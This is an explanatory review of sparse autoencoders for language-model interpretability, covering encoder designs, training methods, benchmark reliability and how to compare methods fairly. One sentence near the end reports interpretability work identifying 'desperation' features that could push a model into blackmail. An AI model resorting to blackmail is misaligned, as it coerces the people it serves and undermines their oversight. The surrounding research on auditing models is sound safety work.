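# Training procedures and architectural complexity in sparse autoencoders

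## What a sparse autoencoder is, and what counts as training or architecture

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that represents the activations of a larger one, usually a language model, as a short sum of learned directions. Researchers train it on those activations and hope that each direction will stand for something a person can recognise, such as an apostrophe or legal language. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's outputs through the algorithms the network has learned. Since 2024, some researchers have improved sparse autoencoders by changing what the encoder computes, while others have kept a simple encoder and changed how they train it. Whether better training can substitute for a better encoder depends partly on what counts as training, a term researchers use loosely.

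### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation vector. Every layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Activation vectors in the residual stream have 768 entries in Pythia-160M and 2,304 in Gemma 2 2B, two open models that many of these papers use.

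Reading such a list one entry at a time, or one neuron at a time in the layers that have neurons, often fails. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, describe the obstacle as polysemanticity, meaning that a single neuron activates in several unrelated contexts, so no short description fits it. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explored in very small networks. A space with 768 dimensions has only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. A network can therefore give each concept its own direction, called a feature, and fit in more features than it has dimensions. Features that are active together interfere with each other, but this interference stays low as long as each feature is rarely active. *Toy Models of Superposition*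 treats superposition itself as likely to carry over to real models, and its findings on geometry and learning dynamics as much less certain to do so.

The case against single neurons is weaker than it once looked. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the neurons in a language model's MLP layers (the layers that transform each token's vector separately) are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders provide, and built a method for tracing circuits directly on those neurons. Many sparse autoencoders instead read the residual stream, where, as Cunningham and colleagues note, there is little reason to expect features to line up with single entries.

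### The ReLU autoencoder

If superposition holds, an activation vector is roughly a sum of a few features from a very long list, and the task is to recover the list. A sparse autoencoder attempts this with two linear maps. Write x for the activation vector. The encoder computes

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

and the decoder computes

x̂ = Dz + c.

W is a matrix with one row per latent, b and c are lists of constants called biases, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. A latent is a hidden unit of the autoencoder, and ideally it matches one feature of the network. Each entry of z is the activation of one latent, and the corresponding column of D is the direction that latent adds to the reconstruction x̂. Some papers subtract the decoder bias from x before encoding, which is equivalent to changing b. The number of latents is called the width, and it is usually many times the number of entries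 in x. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4.

Training adjusts W, b, D and c by gradient descent, over a large stock of activation vectors, to make this loss small:

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latent activations, multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher picks. Ideally, the penalty would be on L0, the number of active latents. But L0 is a count that stays the same when an activation falls from 3 to 2.9, so gradient descent can't minimise it directly.

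For example, suppose an autoencoder has three latents, A, B and C, and its activation vectors have two entries. The latents' decoder directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder rows are the same three directions, every encoder bias is −0.5, and the decoder bias is zero. For the input x = (4, 2), the values before the ReLU are 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 for latent A, 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 for latent B, and −2.4 − 1.6 − 0.5 = −4.5 for latent C, which the ReLU sets to zero. The reconstruction is 3.5 × (1, 0) + 1.5 × (0, 1) = (3.5, 1.5). Two latents are active, so L0 is 2. The squared error is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and the activations sum to 5. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.5 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.

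Training could reduce the L1 penalty without increasing sparsity. If it halved all the latent activations and doubled the decoder columns, the penalty would fall by half and the reconstruction would stay the same. To prevent this, implementations either hold each decoder column at length one or weight each activation in the penalty by the length of its column.

### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty also has a cost, and much of the later work started from it. Consider a single latent whose correct activation on some input is 5, with a decoder direction of length one, and let f be the activation that the encoder assigns. The loss is (5 − f)² + λf. Its derivative, −2(5 − f) + λ, is zero at

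f = 5 − λ/2,

so with λ = 1 the best value is 4.5. The activation comes out too low and training will not correct it, because the loss is 0.25 + 4.5 = 4.75 there and 5 at the true value. The same half unit comes off whatever the true value is. That is a tenth of an activation of 5, half of an activation of 1, and all of an activation of 0.5.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, attribute shrinkage to using the encoder's output to set both which latents are active and how strongly they fire. The L1 penalty is useful for the first but only adds bias to the second. They argue that scaling the activations back up afterwards may not repair everything, because the penalty can also push the encoder and decoder towards worse directions. Gao and colleagues tested a correction by keeping the decoder and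 each input's set of active latents fixed, then solving for the activations that gave the lowest error. The activations rose on average in ReLU autoencoders but not in autoencoders with a TopK encoder, which need no L1 penalty. The correction closed only part of the gap in error between the two types, so shrinkage of the activations cannot explain all of it.

### Dead latents and two scores

Some latents stop firing and are called dead. A latent that is zero on every input receives no gradient through the ReLU, so ordinary training cannot directly revive it. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens, while *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark on artificial data, counts those that never fire across the evaluation set. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90 per cent of latents die without countermeasures, compared with 7 per cent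 in their 16-million-latent autoencoder, which used them.

Two scores for reconstruction come up constantly beside L0. Explained variance is

1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction) / (mean squared error of always guessing the average activation vector).

If guessing the average leaves an error of 10 and the autoencoder leaves 2, explained variance is 0.8. Loss recovered measures the effect on the language model instead. The researcher replaces the activations with their reconstructions while the model runs, and records how well it still predicts the next token. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for sparse autoencoders, define it as

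(R − Z) / (M − Z),

where M is the model's normal prediction loss, R is the loss with reconstructions in place, and Z is the loss with the activations set to zero. With M = 3, R = 3.2 and Z = 10 the score is 6.8/7, or about 0.97.

Even a poor reconstruction can score high on loss recovered, because the measure compares it with zeroing the residual stream, which severely damages the model's predictions. The largest autoencoder of Gao and colleagues scored 98.2 per cent on this kind of measure, yet GPT-4 with that autoencoder inserted predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

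### Four other encoders

In the three-latent example, suppose the input is x = (4, 0.3), where the 0.3 is stray interference and B's concept is absent. With encoder biases of zero, the ReLU encoder gives A = 4 and B = 0.3, so B is a false positive. Biases of −0.5 set B to zero but also reduce A to 3.5, and the squared error rises from zero to 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses a picture of this dilemma to explain why later encoders do better than ReLU encoders, which can remove weak false positives only by underestimating the real activations.

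The Gated encoder separates the two jobs:

z = H(Gx + g) ⊙ ReLU(Wx + b)

H is 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The gate has its own weights, G and g, and determines which latents are active, while the ReLU part determines how strongly they activate. During training, the L1 penalty applies only to the gate. In the version that Rajamanoharan and colleagues recommend, each row of W is a rescaled copy of the matching row of G, so the encoder has only two more parameters per latent than a ReLU encoder.

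The JumpReLU encoder starts from the same values as the ReLU encoder, p = Wx + b, and gives each latent i its own learned threshold θᵢ:

zᵢ = pᵢ if pᵢ > θᵢ, and 0 otherwise.

An activation above the threshold passes through unchanged. With biases of zero and thresholds of 0.5, the example gives A = 4 and B = 0, for an error of 0.09. Training penalises L0 directly. Because a step function has no useful gradient, *Jumping Ahead* uses an estimate based on values in a narrow window around the threshold.

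The TopK encoder has no threshold:

z = TopK(Wx + b)

The TopK activation function keeps the k largest values for each input and sets the rest to zero. The researcher sets L0, the number of active latents, by choosing k, so the loss needs no sparsity penalty. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the drawback that every token gets exactly k latents, regardless of how much there is to represent.

BatchTopK relaxes this. For a batch of B inputs,

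z = p for the B × k largest values in the whole batch, and 0 elsewhere,

so L0 equals k only on average. Suppose a batch consists of (4, 2), (4, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.1), with k = 1 and biases of zero in the small autoencoder. TopK keeps one latent for each input, and the squared errors add up to 4 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 4.1. BatchTopK keeps the three largest values, which are 4, 4 and 2. The vector (4, 2) gets two latents, (0.2, 0.1) gets none, and the total error falls to 0.14. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, saw the same flexibility in practice, with a single active latent on some inputs and more than 80 on others.

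If this were left unchanged, the latents active on one token would depend on which other tokens were in its batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore switch to one fixed threshold for all latents after training. They estimate it by averaging the smallest activation kept in each batch over many batches.

### Where the line falls

Architecture here means the computation that a finished autoencoder performs on a new activation vector. Training means everything that affects only the weights used in that computation, including the loss and its extra terms, any schedule for them, the starting point, and the data. Someone given the finished weights must know the architecture to compute z and x̂ correctly, but doesn't need to know how the weights were trained. Width is part of the architecture by this definition, though any of the encoders can have any width.

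Karvonen and colleagues sort improvements differently, into network structure, activation function and loss function. That sorting is sensible, but they list all seven methods they tested as "Evaluated SAE Architectures", including two they had classed as loss functions. One is p-annealing, which gradually reshapes the sparsity penalty during training and produces an ordinary ReLU autoencoder. The other is the Matryoshka loss, which requires each nested subset of the latents to reconstruct the input.

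| Method | Heading in Karvonen and colleagues | Computation after training | Present only in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | the original design | cut-off at zero | L1 penalty |
| p-annealing | loss function | cut-off at zero | changing penalty |
| Matryoshka loss | loss function | that of whichever encoder it trains | nested reconstruction terms |
| Gated | network structure | one threshold per latent, if gate and magnitude share directions | L1 penalty on the gate, auxiliary reconstruction |
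| JumpReLU | activation function | one threshold per latent | L0 penalty, estimated gradient |
| TopK | activation function | k largest values per input | auxiliary loss against dead latents |
| BatchTopK | activation function | one threshold for all latents | selection across the batch, auxiliary loss |

The Matryoshka loss is fairly easy to classify as part of training. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a change in the training procedure, and in the paper's toy experiment the Matryoshka and standard models have the same encoder and decoder. However, the experiments on Gemma 2 2B combine the loss with BatchTopK, so comparing those autoencoders with a plain ReLU one involves two changes at once.

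A reparameterised encoder looks more like new architecture than it is. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, do not adjust the encoder matrix directly. They train a free vector a for each latent and compute the latent's encoder row w from it and from the decoder column d:

w = a + αd, with α = (1 − a·d) / ‖d‖²

This choice of α makes the inner product of w and d exactly one. The formula runs at every training step. Once training ends, one can compute w for every latent, store the results as an ordinary matrix and discard the free vectors, so the method counts as training by the practical test. Tied weights must then count as training too. Cunningham and colleagues used them in their early autoencoders, where the encoder matrix is the transpose of the decoder matrix. This rule only narrows the range of weights that can result, and someone running the finished network could ignore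 it, though many people would call it an architectural choice.

BatchTopK changes both training and architecture. The threshold that remains after training is architecture, since a ReLU encoder has nothing like it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent survey, describes BatchTopK autoencoders as using the JumpReLU function at inference, with one global threshold. The selection across the batch is training, and Bussmann and colleagues call BatchTopK "a training method" in their abstract.

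A JumpReLU encoder has a separate threshold for each latent and learns it during training, whereas no gradient reaches the BatchTopK threshold. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) offers this as a possible reason why JumpReLU autoencoders seem to cope better with a high L0. The two encoders differ less in what they can compute. Doubling a latent's encoder row, bias and threshold while halving its decoder column leaves the reconstruction unchanged. If decoder columns may have any length, one can rescale a JumpReLU autoencoder in this way until all its thresholds are equal. Separate thresholds therefore let the encoder compute more only when the columns have a fixed length.

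Similarly, Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that when a Gated encoder's gate and magnitude part share their directions, it computes exactly what a JumpReLU encoder computes. The two then have the same architecture and differ only in how they are trained. In *Jumping Ahead*, JumpReLU autoencoders reconstructed the activations of Gemma 2 9B more faithfully than Gated ones at any given sparsity. On this definition, that advantage comes from training.

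The definition is easier to apply to methods than to experiments, because an experiment can change both architecture and training at once. Someone who replaces a ReLU encoder with TopK also drops the L1 penalty and usually adds an auxiliary loss against dead latents, but only the change of encoder is architectural. These changes can be separated because weights trained with one encoder can often be run with another. Gao and colleagues swapped the activation function after training and found that it was sometimes more efficient to train a ReLU autoencoder with a weak L1 penalty and then run it with TopK or JumpReLU than to reach the same sparsity with a stronger penalty. However, autoencoders trained with TopK got substantially worse when run with a k well above the one used in training.

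## Three views on what makes a sparse autoencoder better

Researchers broadly agree on what goes wrong with a plain ReLU autoencoder. Its activations are too low, many of its latents die, and a second run from a different random start often learns noticeably different latents. They disagree about the cause. Some blame the training and expect the same encoder to do well once it is trained properly (the training view). Others think the encoder's form limits how well it can do, however it is trained (the encoder view). A smaller group, mainly David Chanin and his co-authors, doubts that current tests can confirm small gains from better training or better encoders, and also doubts the target that the other two groups usually aim for (the measurement view). Few people hold any of these views in a pure form.

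### The encoder is adequate but poorly trained

The training view starts from the L1 penalty. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) points out that L1 is only a stand-in for L0, the number of active latents. Finding the code with the fewest active latents is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in general. L1 is the closest convex substitute, and a convex penalty adds no false minima of its own where gradient descent could get stuck. But L1 depends on how strongly a latent fires, while the researcher only wanted to penalize whether it fires. The paper's remedy, p-annealing, penalizes each activation raised to a power p and lowers p during training. At p = 1, which is the L1 penalty, an activation of 5 is penalized five times as much as an activation of 1. At p = 0.2, where the schedule ends,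 it is penalized about 1.4 times as much, which is much closer to counting active latents.

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues report that the resulting ReLU autoencoder performs about as well as a Gated one, which they say needs 50 per cent more computation per pass. The difference at run time is probably smaller. A Gated autoencoder with separate matrices for gate and magnitude takes three matrix multiplications per pass, including the decoder, compared with two for a ReLU autoencoder. But in the version Rajamanoharan and colleagues recommend, the gate and magnitude share directions, so it needs only one encoder matrix.

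Brzozowski and Chung instead trace dead and unstable latents to ordinary training, which leaves too much undetermined. For each latent they compute an alignment score, the inner product w · d of its encoder row w and its decoder column d. A score of 1 means that the input d produces an activation of 1, before any bias. The simplest case, with one latent, one input x and no biases, shows why 1 is the right value. Perfect reconstruction requires x = (w · x)d, so x must be a positive multiple of d, say x = sd. Substituting gives sd = s(w · d)d, so w · d = 1.

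In trained autoencoders many latents score close to 1, but a substantial group scores close to 0, and Brzozowski and Chung conjecture that the low scorers are artefacts. The usual loss does not correct them. They also say that many different sets of weights reach about the same loss, so the random initialization determines which set a run ends up with, and that gradient descent can always lower the penalty by permanently switching off a latent. They propose aligned training, which holds every score at exactly 1. They compare this restriction on the encoder to the use of convolutional layers in image models. An unrestricted layer could in principle learn the same weights as a convolutional one, but the restriction makes those weights much easier to find.

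The derivation for one latent doesn't automatically extend to thousands of overlapping latents, where the evidence for the alignment score is correlational. The score correlates at 0.65 with how closely a second autoencoder reproduces the latent, but at only 0.32 with automated interpretability ratings. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a person could understand a particular latent.

### The encoder's form sets the limit

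The encoder view has a modest version and a strong one. The modest version comes from the Gated and JumpReLU work of Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the TopK work of Gao and colleagues at OpenAI. According to this version, a ReLU encoder cannot both reject false positives and measure true activations correctly, but a small addition (a gate, a threshold or a top-k rule) is enough to fix this. All the resulting encoders still work in a single pass.

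O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue for the strong version, that one pass is not enough. They compare sparse autoencoders with sparse coding, an older technique that solves an optimisation problem for every input to find a combination of a few directions. A sparse autoencoder replaces that search with one quick calculation, learned in advance. The resulting shortfall is called the amortisation gap, and they prove that an encoder made of a linear map and a nonlinearity must have one, even where the correct code is recoverable in principle.

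For example, suppose latent A stands for the direction (1, 0), latent E stands for (0.6, 0.8), and the input is (3, 4), which is exactly five units of E. If A's encoder row equals A's direction, the encoder gives A a value of 3, the same as if the input contained three units of A. A step-by-step method can subtract E's contribution first and find nothing left for A, but a single-pass encoder computes A's value independently of E's. Training can fix this pair by changing A's row to (1, −0.75), which still gives 1 for A's direction and now gives 0 for E's. But with 768 dimensions and many thousands of features, no row can be perpendicular to all the other directions at once.

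According to O'Neill and colleagues, early researchers kept the encoder simple because they worried that a stronger one might extract features that the language model doesn't use. O'Neill and colleagues consider this too cautious, since a layer's activations result from many rounds of computation and a simple encoder may be too weak to decode them. They add that a stronger encoder can keep the linear decoder, which researchers need for steering (changing a model's behaviour by adding a latent's direction to its activations). These arguments don't fully answer the worry, because later layers also read the residual stream largely through linear maps, so a feature that only a complex encoder can detect may well be one the model doesn't use.

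TopK and JumpReLU encoders also begin with a single linear map, so the strong version appears to count against them too. O'Neill and colleagues did not measure the gap for either encoder and list that as future work.

### Small gains are hard to confirm, and the target may be wrong

The measurement view focuses on the tests used to compare autoencoders. A researcher changes a penalty, an activation function or an auxiliary loss and shows a small gain on a standard test, and others build on the winner. Chanin (2026) argues in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that this works only if the tests rank autoencoders correctly. Otherwise, researchers build on gains that are only noise and overlook real improvements. Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, audited its tests and found that even the most reliable one separates variants of the same design poorly.

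A more basic objection to the usual goal of low reconstruction error at a given L0 is that wrong latents can score better than right ones. Suppose an autoencoder has room for one latent, and the activations contain two features, "dog" at (1, 0) and "poodle" at (0, 1). Most inputs have neither. Half the inputs with a dog also have a poodle, so their activation is (1, 1), and the rest are (1, 0). A latent along "dog" has a squared error of 0 on (1, 0) and 1 on (1, 1), for an average of 0.5. A latent along (0.8, 0.6), a blend of the two features, has errors of 0.36 and 0.04, for an average of 0.2. Both latents fire on the same inputs, so L0 is identical, and gradient descent moves towards the blend. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that real autoencoders always face this problem, because a language model has more features than any autoencoder has latents. *Sparse but Wrong* adds that training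 at the wrong L0 also produces wrong latents.

In *SplInterp*, Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025) derive the most accurate autoencoder in a broad class that includes ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders. It divides activation space into regions and fits a separate set of directions in each one. The same unit then stands for unrelated things in different regions, so the code as a whole has no fixed meaning. A sparse autoencoder gives up some accuracy to use one list of directions everywhere, which there would be no reason to do if reconstruction were the only goal.

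This reasoning also weakens the strong version of the encoder view. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested an encoder that picks latents one at a time, subtracting each before picking the next. On artificial data it reconstructed best but matched the true features poorly, and they suggest that it used its extra power to fit accidental overlaps between features. Every type of autoencoder they tried fell short. The data satisfy by construction the assumption that features are directions, so they rule out that assumption as the cause. They blame architectures and training instead, and want more work on both.

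### When a tuned simple encoder meets a complex one

Suppose someone trains a ReLU autoencoder with every known refinement and compares it with a more complex one trained with equal care, at the same width and L0 and on the same data.

On the training view, the gap between simple and complex encoders should shrink towards zero as tuning improves. Brzozowski and Chung regard shrinkage and misalignment as separate faults, so fixing both should help more than fixing either alone. The same fixes could also help complex encoders, and Brzozowski and Chung report improvements for TopK and BatchTopK too. This complicates the comparison, which shows little unless both kinds of encoder get the fixes.

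If the encoder view is right, the gap should level off above zero. In the modest version of this view, a threshold or a top-k rule should capture most of the available improvement. In the strong version, encoders with those rules should still perform worse than a deeper encoder or a solver that works on each input, most clearly where the activations hold enough information to recover the code. A fairly clean test is to keep a trained decoder fixed and replace only the encoder with a solver, so that any improvement in the codes cannot come from better decoder directions.

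If the measurement view is right, when two methods score similarly, which one comes out ahead will change with the random seed and the choice of test. The method that explains more variance may produce latents that match known features no better, or even worse.

A result from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso counts against the strong version of the encoder view. They trained logistic regression probes, which are linear classifiers that learn from labelled examples, on their artificial activations. The probes detected features with a mean F1 score of 0.97, against about 0.88 for the best autoencoder. (F1 combines false alarms and misses into one number, with a maximum of 1.) A probe is a linear map with a cut-off, which is the same form as one latent of a ReLU encoder. So weights that detect these features much better exist, but training an autoencoder did not find them. The modest version of the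 view still stands, because the probes had labels, which autoencoders lack, and a good detector may still measure strength badly.

The disagreement also depends on how much of the complex encoders' advantage comes from avoiding shrinkage. If nearly all of it does, a better penalty should be enough. Gao and colleagues corrected for shrinkage in trained ReLU autoencoders, but this closed only part of the gap to TopK, which is some evidence against the simplest form of the training view. The evidence is not decisive, because they left the learned directions unchanged, and a better penalty might have improved those too.

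Both the training view and the encoder view rely heavily on reconstruction as evidence. Brzozowski and Chung also cite a SAEBench test called spurious correlation removal, which checks whether deleting a few latents rids a classifier of an unwanted cue, but Chanin recommends that people stop using that test. Without it, their evidence is mostly lower reconstruction error, fewer dead latents and more consistent results across seeds. Consistency is useful for reproducing findings, but separate runs can make the same mistake, as in the dog and poodle example, where every run would learn much the same blend.

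### Whether sparse autoencoders repay the effort

Some researchers doubt that any of these improvements matters much. Chanin cites work in which plain logistic regression beat classifiers built on latents, and prompting beat steering with them. Budd and colleagues report that latents from a transformer with random weights earned automated interpretability scores very similar to those from a trained one, and that Google DeepMind's interpretability team considered sparse autoencoders useful but not transformative. In December 2025, that team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it was moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems directly. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that researchers can study a network's own neurons without first training a second model to untangle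 them. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had shifted from its long-term aim of decomposing whole networks towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic's researchers have nonetheless kept using such tools. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026 describes how they worked out which of several similar "desperation" features, from a related kind of dictionary, could push a model into blackmail, and the June 2026 issue calls sparse autoencoders "a valuable tool". They also have a newer alternative that translates activations into written descriptions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was used to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

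## How a fair comparison is set up and measured

One sparse autoencoder may outscore another because it has a better encoder or better training, but also because it has a higher L0, a greater width, more training data or a lucky random initialization. Researchers try to hold these other factors equal, which takes care because several of them are outcomes of training and can't be set directly.

### What has to be equal

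Nearly every score depends on L0, the average number of latents an autoencoder uses per input. An autoencoder with a higher L0 usually reconstructs better, whatever its encoder. Suppose design P explains 75 per cent of the variance at an L0 of 40, and design Q explains 78 per cent at an L0 of 60. Q's higher score doesn't show that it is the better design, because P might reach 79 per cent if retrained to an L0 of 60.

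Comparing designs at a single matched L0 can also mislead, because the gap between them changes with L0. Karvonen and colleagues found clear differences in loss recovered at L0 values below 100, with BatchTopK best and ReLU worst. Between 100 and 500, most methods scored about the same, and only p-annealing and ReLU scored lower. Testing only at an L0 of 300 would therefore miss the difference between TopK and Gated encoders that appears at 50. On a test of whether a single latent can identify a labelled concept, wide ReLU autoencoders did best, but only at L0 values above 200, which few researchers test.

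Karvonen and colleagues advise training several autoencoders at L0 values from 20 to 200, alongside directly comparable baselines. A real improvement raises the curve of performance against L0, whereas a method that only changes L0 moves along the same curve.

A researcher can set L0 directly with a TopK encoder, but with a penalty they choose λ and find out L0 only after training. Karvonen and colleagues aimed for six L0 values between 20 and 640, and acknowledge that autoencoders trained with a penalty could miss them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a controller that strengthens the penalty while L0 is above the target and weakens it while L0 is below. This matches L0 closely, but the penalty keeps changing during training, so their L1 baseline is not quite the standard L1 autoencoder, which has a constant penalty.

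If two autoencoders differ in width, the comparison can favour either one, depending on the metric. When Karvonen and colleagues increased the width from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, scores for loss recovered and automated interpretability generally rose, but absorption got worse for most methods. Absorption occurs when a general latent, such as "starts with S", fails to fire on some tokens because a more specific latent covers them.

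Dead latents also make the nominal width misleading. If 30 per cent of 65,000 latents are dead, the autoencoder has only 45,500 working latents. Karvonen and colleagues sample only live latents for automated interpretability, so that score may not fall when latents die. Dead latents can also make a method look worse than it is. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka autoencoders did badly at low L0 and attributed this to dead latents. A better auxiliary loss reduced the number of dead latents and raised the scores.

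The activations should come from the same model and layer, and ideally from the same text in the same order, as in Karvonen and colleagues' experiments. A new autoencoder and a downloaded one usually differ in training data and settings as well as in the method being tested. Even the result of a fair comparison may not carry over to another model. On one test, nested losses had a clear advantage on Gemma 2 2B but not on Pythia-160M.

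Training length matters most when the differences between methods are small. Karvonen and colleagues scored TopK and ReLU autoencoders at several points during training on 500 million tokens. They found that many metrics were most of the way to their final values after 50 million tokens and improved slowly after that. A method that only learns faster can therefore score better at 50 million tokens but no longer do so at 500 million.

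Autoencoders trained on the same number of tokens can use different amounts of computation. In the same experiments, training an autoencoder with 65,000 latents took about 16 times as much computation as training one with 4,000. The differences are smaller at equal width, but a nested loss requires several reconstructions per step, and a Matching Pursuit encoder selects its latents one after another. Matching tokens favours the method that uses more computation per token, while matching computation lets the other method train on more data. Either choice is defensible if the paper states which one it used.

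Random seeds affect both the latents and the scores. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared autoencoders with 131,000 latents that differed only in their seed, and found that only 30 per cent of the latents were shared. Scores can vary much less. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used five seeds per setting on artificial data, and for most methods the spread in scores was too small to see on their charts. The spread is often larger on language models, where many researchers have enough compute for only one run per setting.

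Tuning effort is the hardest of these to equalise. It probably also matters most for separating the effects of training from those of architecture, because a badly tuned ReLU baseline makes any new encoder look necessary. Identical settings do not solve the problem. Karvonen and colleagues used one learning rate for every method, which rules out favouritism, but that rate may still suit some methods better than others.

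Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned more, though unevenly. They adjusted JumpReLU's starting threshold, gradient window and initial weights to suit their artificial data, and designed a new auxiliary loss for Matryoshka autoencoders. Their L1 autoencoder instead followed a recipe from April 2024. Dead latents were not a problem for it, so it probably did not need an auxiliary loss, but the uneven tuning makes its mostly low scores weaker evidence against the ReLU encoder than they seem.

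Trying more settings also inflates a method's best score by chance. For example, two equally good methods might have scores that vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.01. If a researcher runs the baseline once and the new method with 20 settings that make no real difference, the best of the 20 will on average score about 0.019 above the baseline. To avoid this, the researcher can give both methods the same number of trial runs and then score the chosen settings again with fresh seeds.

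### Crossing encoders with training methods

Even when all of this is equal, comparing two finished methods cannot separate encoder from training if both have changed. That takes a crossed design, in which researchers train each encoder both with and without each training method. Here are some invented values of explained variance, all at the same L0:

| | Old training | New training |
|---|---|---|
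| ReLU encoder | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Threshold encoder | 0.77 | 0.80 |

A paper that introduced the threshold encoder and the new training together would report a gain of 0.10, from 0.70 to 0.80. The full table shows that the threshold adds 0.07 under the old training but only 0.02 under the new. The new training already provides most of the threshold's benefit, as the training view predicts.

If the 0.80 were 0.85 instead, the threshold would add 0.07 under either training method, so better training would have replaced none of its benefit. In both cases, a well-trained ReLU encoder (0.78) beats a threshold encoder with the old training (0.77). A paper that shows only a better-trained ReLU autoencoder catching up with a more complex one therefore leaves open whether better training replaces the benefit of the added complexity.

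Some training procedures can't be meaningfully combined with some architectures. For example, p-annealing gradually changes the shape of the sparsity penalty, but a TopK encoder doesn't need a sparsity penalty. A researcher could gradually lower k instead, but that is a different method.

Existing experiments fill in only part of the table. Karvonen and colleagues tested the Matryoshka loss only with BatchTopK and p-annealing only with ReLU, so their results don't show whether either method would have the same effect with other encoders. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) combined five encoders with six levels of L0 on three language models, for 90 autoencoders in all. This separates the encoder's effect from that of sparsity, but they did not vary the training method independently.

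One study's main finding is that the ranking of sparse autoencoders depends on the score used, so a method that wins on one score may well lose on another. The study ranked autoencoders by automated interpretability and by how well their latents steered the model. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. This means the more interpretable of two autoencoders was also better for steering in about 65 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Agreement was stronger at an L0 of about 50, where tau was 0.54, but there was no reliable agreement at an L0 of about 520.

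### SAEBench

SAEBench is the de facto standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders, according to Chanin. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 autoencoders for it, covering seven methods, three widths and L0 values from 20 to 1,000, on middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. There are eight metrics:

| Metric | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Run the language model on reconstructions and see how well it still predicts text |
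| Automated interpretability | Have a language model describe a latent from examples, then use the description to predict which new passages activate it |
| Sparse probing | Train a classifier for a concept, such as French text, on only a few latents |
| Feature absorption | Check whether the latent for a first letter misses tokens that other latents cover |
| RAVEL | Swap latent values so that the model places Paris in Japan but still has Parisians speak French |
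| Unlearning | Suppress latents linked to dangerous biology and see whether other knowledge survives |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Train a classifier on data where profession and gender coincide, delete the latents tied to gender, and see whether it gets better at judging profession |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Delete the latents tied to one profession and see whether only that profession's classifier gets worse |

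These tests run on real language models and can reveal trade-offs that reconstruction metrics miss. For example, SAEs trained with the Matryoshka loss reconstruct slightly worse but lead on several other metrics. SAEBench cannot show whether a latent matches a feature the model uses, because nobody has a list of those features. Most of the tests rely on labelled concepts, such as professions and first letters, so they examine only a small fraction of the latents. Karvonen and colleagues do not combine the eight metrics into one score, since any weighting would be arbitrary.

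Sparse probing and automated interpretability use only an autoencoder's latent activations, so they don't test its decoder. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a released JumpReLU autoencoder, so that each latent added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. Sparse probing barely changed, from 0.858 to 0.857, and automated interpretability stayed at 0.790, but RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290. A training method that improved the decoder without changing the latent activations would therefore not improve scores on sparse probing or automated interpretability.

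Chanin also tried an autoencoder with random weights and a threshold that gave it the same L0. It still scored 0.744 on sparse probing, so a score of 0.75 on this test means very little.

### SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make up for the missing list of features by generating data from known ones. Their benchmark, SynthSAEBench, produces activation vectors with 768 entries from 16,384 features, of which 34 on average are active in each vector. Most of the features belong to hierarchies, in which a specific feature can be active only when a more general one is. Some features are common, many are rare, and their activity is partly correlated.

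The autoencoders are deliberately given too few latents (4,096) to mimic the shortage in real autoencoders. Training one takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single H100 GPU, so it is practical to repeat every setting with several seeds.

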